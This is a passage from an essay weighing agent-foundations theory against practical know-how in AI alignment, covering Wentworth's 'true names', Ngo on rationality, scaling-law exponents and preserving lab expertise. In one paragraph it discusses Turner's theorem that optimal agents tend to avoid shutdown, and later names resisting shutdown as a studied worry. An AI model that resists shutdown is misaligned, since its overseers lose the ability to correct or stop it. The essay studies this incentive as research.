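v = √(gR) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,400,000) ≈ 7,900 metres a second.

No gunner could have found this by practice, because no cannon fires anywhere near that fast. If Soares is right that practice on today's systems won't prepare anyone for the dangerous ones, researchers would need this kind of knowledge.

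John Wentworth, an independent researcher, makes a more specific argument in *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (2022). He imagines engineers who worry that a device leaks secrets by radio. They make sure that the leaked signal has no correlation with the secret one, and a clever eavesdropper reads the secret anyway. To see how, let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak Y be X². The correlation is zero, but whoever receives a 0 knows that X is 0. The engineers should have used mutual information,

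I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))],

which is 0.92 bits in this example and reaches zero only when the leak reveals nothing at all. With the right definition, they don't have to guess what the next eavesdropper will try. Wentworth calls such definitions "true names" and hopes to find them for notions like an agent's goals. They would do for alignment what Polanyi's formula can't do for cyclists, since a machine could apply them directly and under any amount of pressure.

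Critics argue that nobody has found many, and that the existing theorems are not about trained networks. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. In the simplest version, an agent can either shut down or go to a room with three exits. If its rewards for the four outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent avoids shutdown three times in four. The proof is sound, but developers do not draw a network's goals at random, and a trained network does not choose the optimal action for some fixed reward. Turner has since warned against applying such results to trained systems as if these differences didn't matter.

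In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can define exactly, or like evolutionary fitness, a useful idea that doesn't come with a short formula for predicting what an animal will look like. If it is more like fitness, we may never learn much about any particular agent from theorems about ideal ones.

The rocket analogy also gives theory too much credit. Newton could test his theory against the motions of the Moon and planets centuries before spaceflight, but agent foundations has nothing comparable to test its theories on. When engineers built a Moon rocket, they used the laws of motion to calculate its path, but they stopped its F-1 engines from exploding by trying one arrangement of baffles after another.

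Agent foundations records almost nothing of what alignment practitioners know today. Someone who had read all of its literature and nothing else could not train a model to refuse a dangerous request, or choose a value for β. The field's defenders would mostly accept this, because they want knowledge that nobody has yet. That is a reasonable aim, but the field can't be credited with preserving practitioners' skills. So far it has mainly passed on a set of named worries, such as an agent's incentive to resist shutdown, and evaluators have turned some of them into tests.

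The field itself also depends on unwritten skill. AI systems can now prove very hard theorems, so a shortage of proofs may soon stop holding it back. But somebody still has to decide which definition of a goal is worth proving things about, and a proof checker can't help with that. Few people have practised making that judgment for long. MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways in 2024, and a community that small could lose its sense of which approaches had failed, and why, sooner than the group theorists did.

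### Carriers between theory and craft

Most of the know-how that alignment researchers can pass on today takes less ambitious forms than theorems. One is the empirical regularity, a formula that fits the data although nobody can fully explain it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how large a language model should be for a given amount of computing, C, and found that the best size grew as C^0.73. Developers with ten times the computing would therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of about 0.5, which means making the model about 3.2 times larger and using more of the computing to train it on extra text. They attributed part of the difference to one training setting that the OpenAI team had not adjusted to the length of each run.

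Newcomers could use the 2020 formula without an apprenticeship, but it led many of them to build models that were too big for their data. Like a laser builder's habit, it was flawed because it included an unstated setting that nobody had thought to vary. Because the formula was explicit, though, another laboratory could check it and find the fault within two years.

Code and benchmarks also carry know-how, but both go out of date. Code stops running as the software around it changes, and models may learn to recognise a benchmark. A regularity at least comes with a range of measurements, so a user can see when she is outside that range.

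A laboratory could also train a model on the practice itself: the experiments, failed runs, arguments in chat and people's reasons for abandoning ideas. The model could answer a newcomer's questions at any hour, and the laboratory could keep an exact copy after the staff had left. It might hold some knowledge that none of them had put into words. But because it would have been trained on work with one kind of system, it might wrongly attribute problems in a new kind to familiar faults, as Kasper's engineers did. The laboratory could test for that by giving it old cases in which the experts had been wrong and checking whether it repeats their mistakes.
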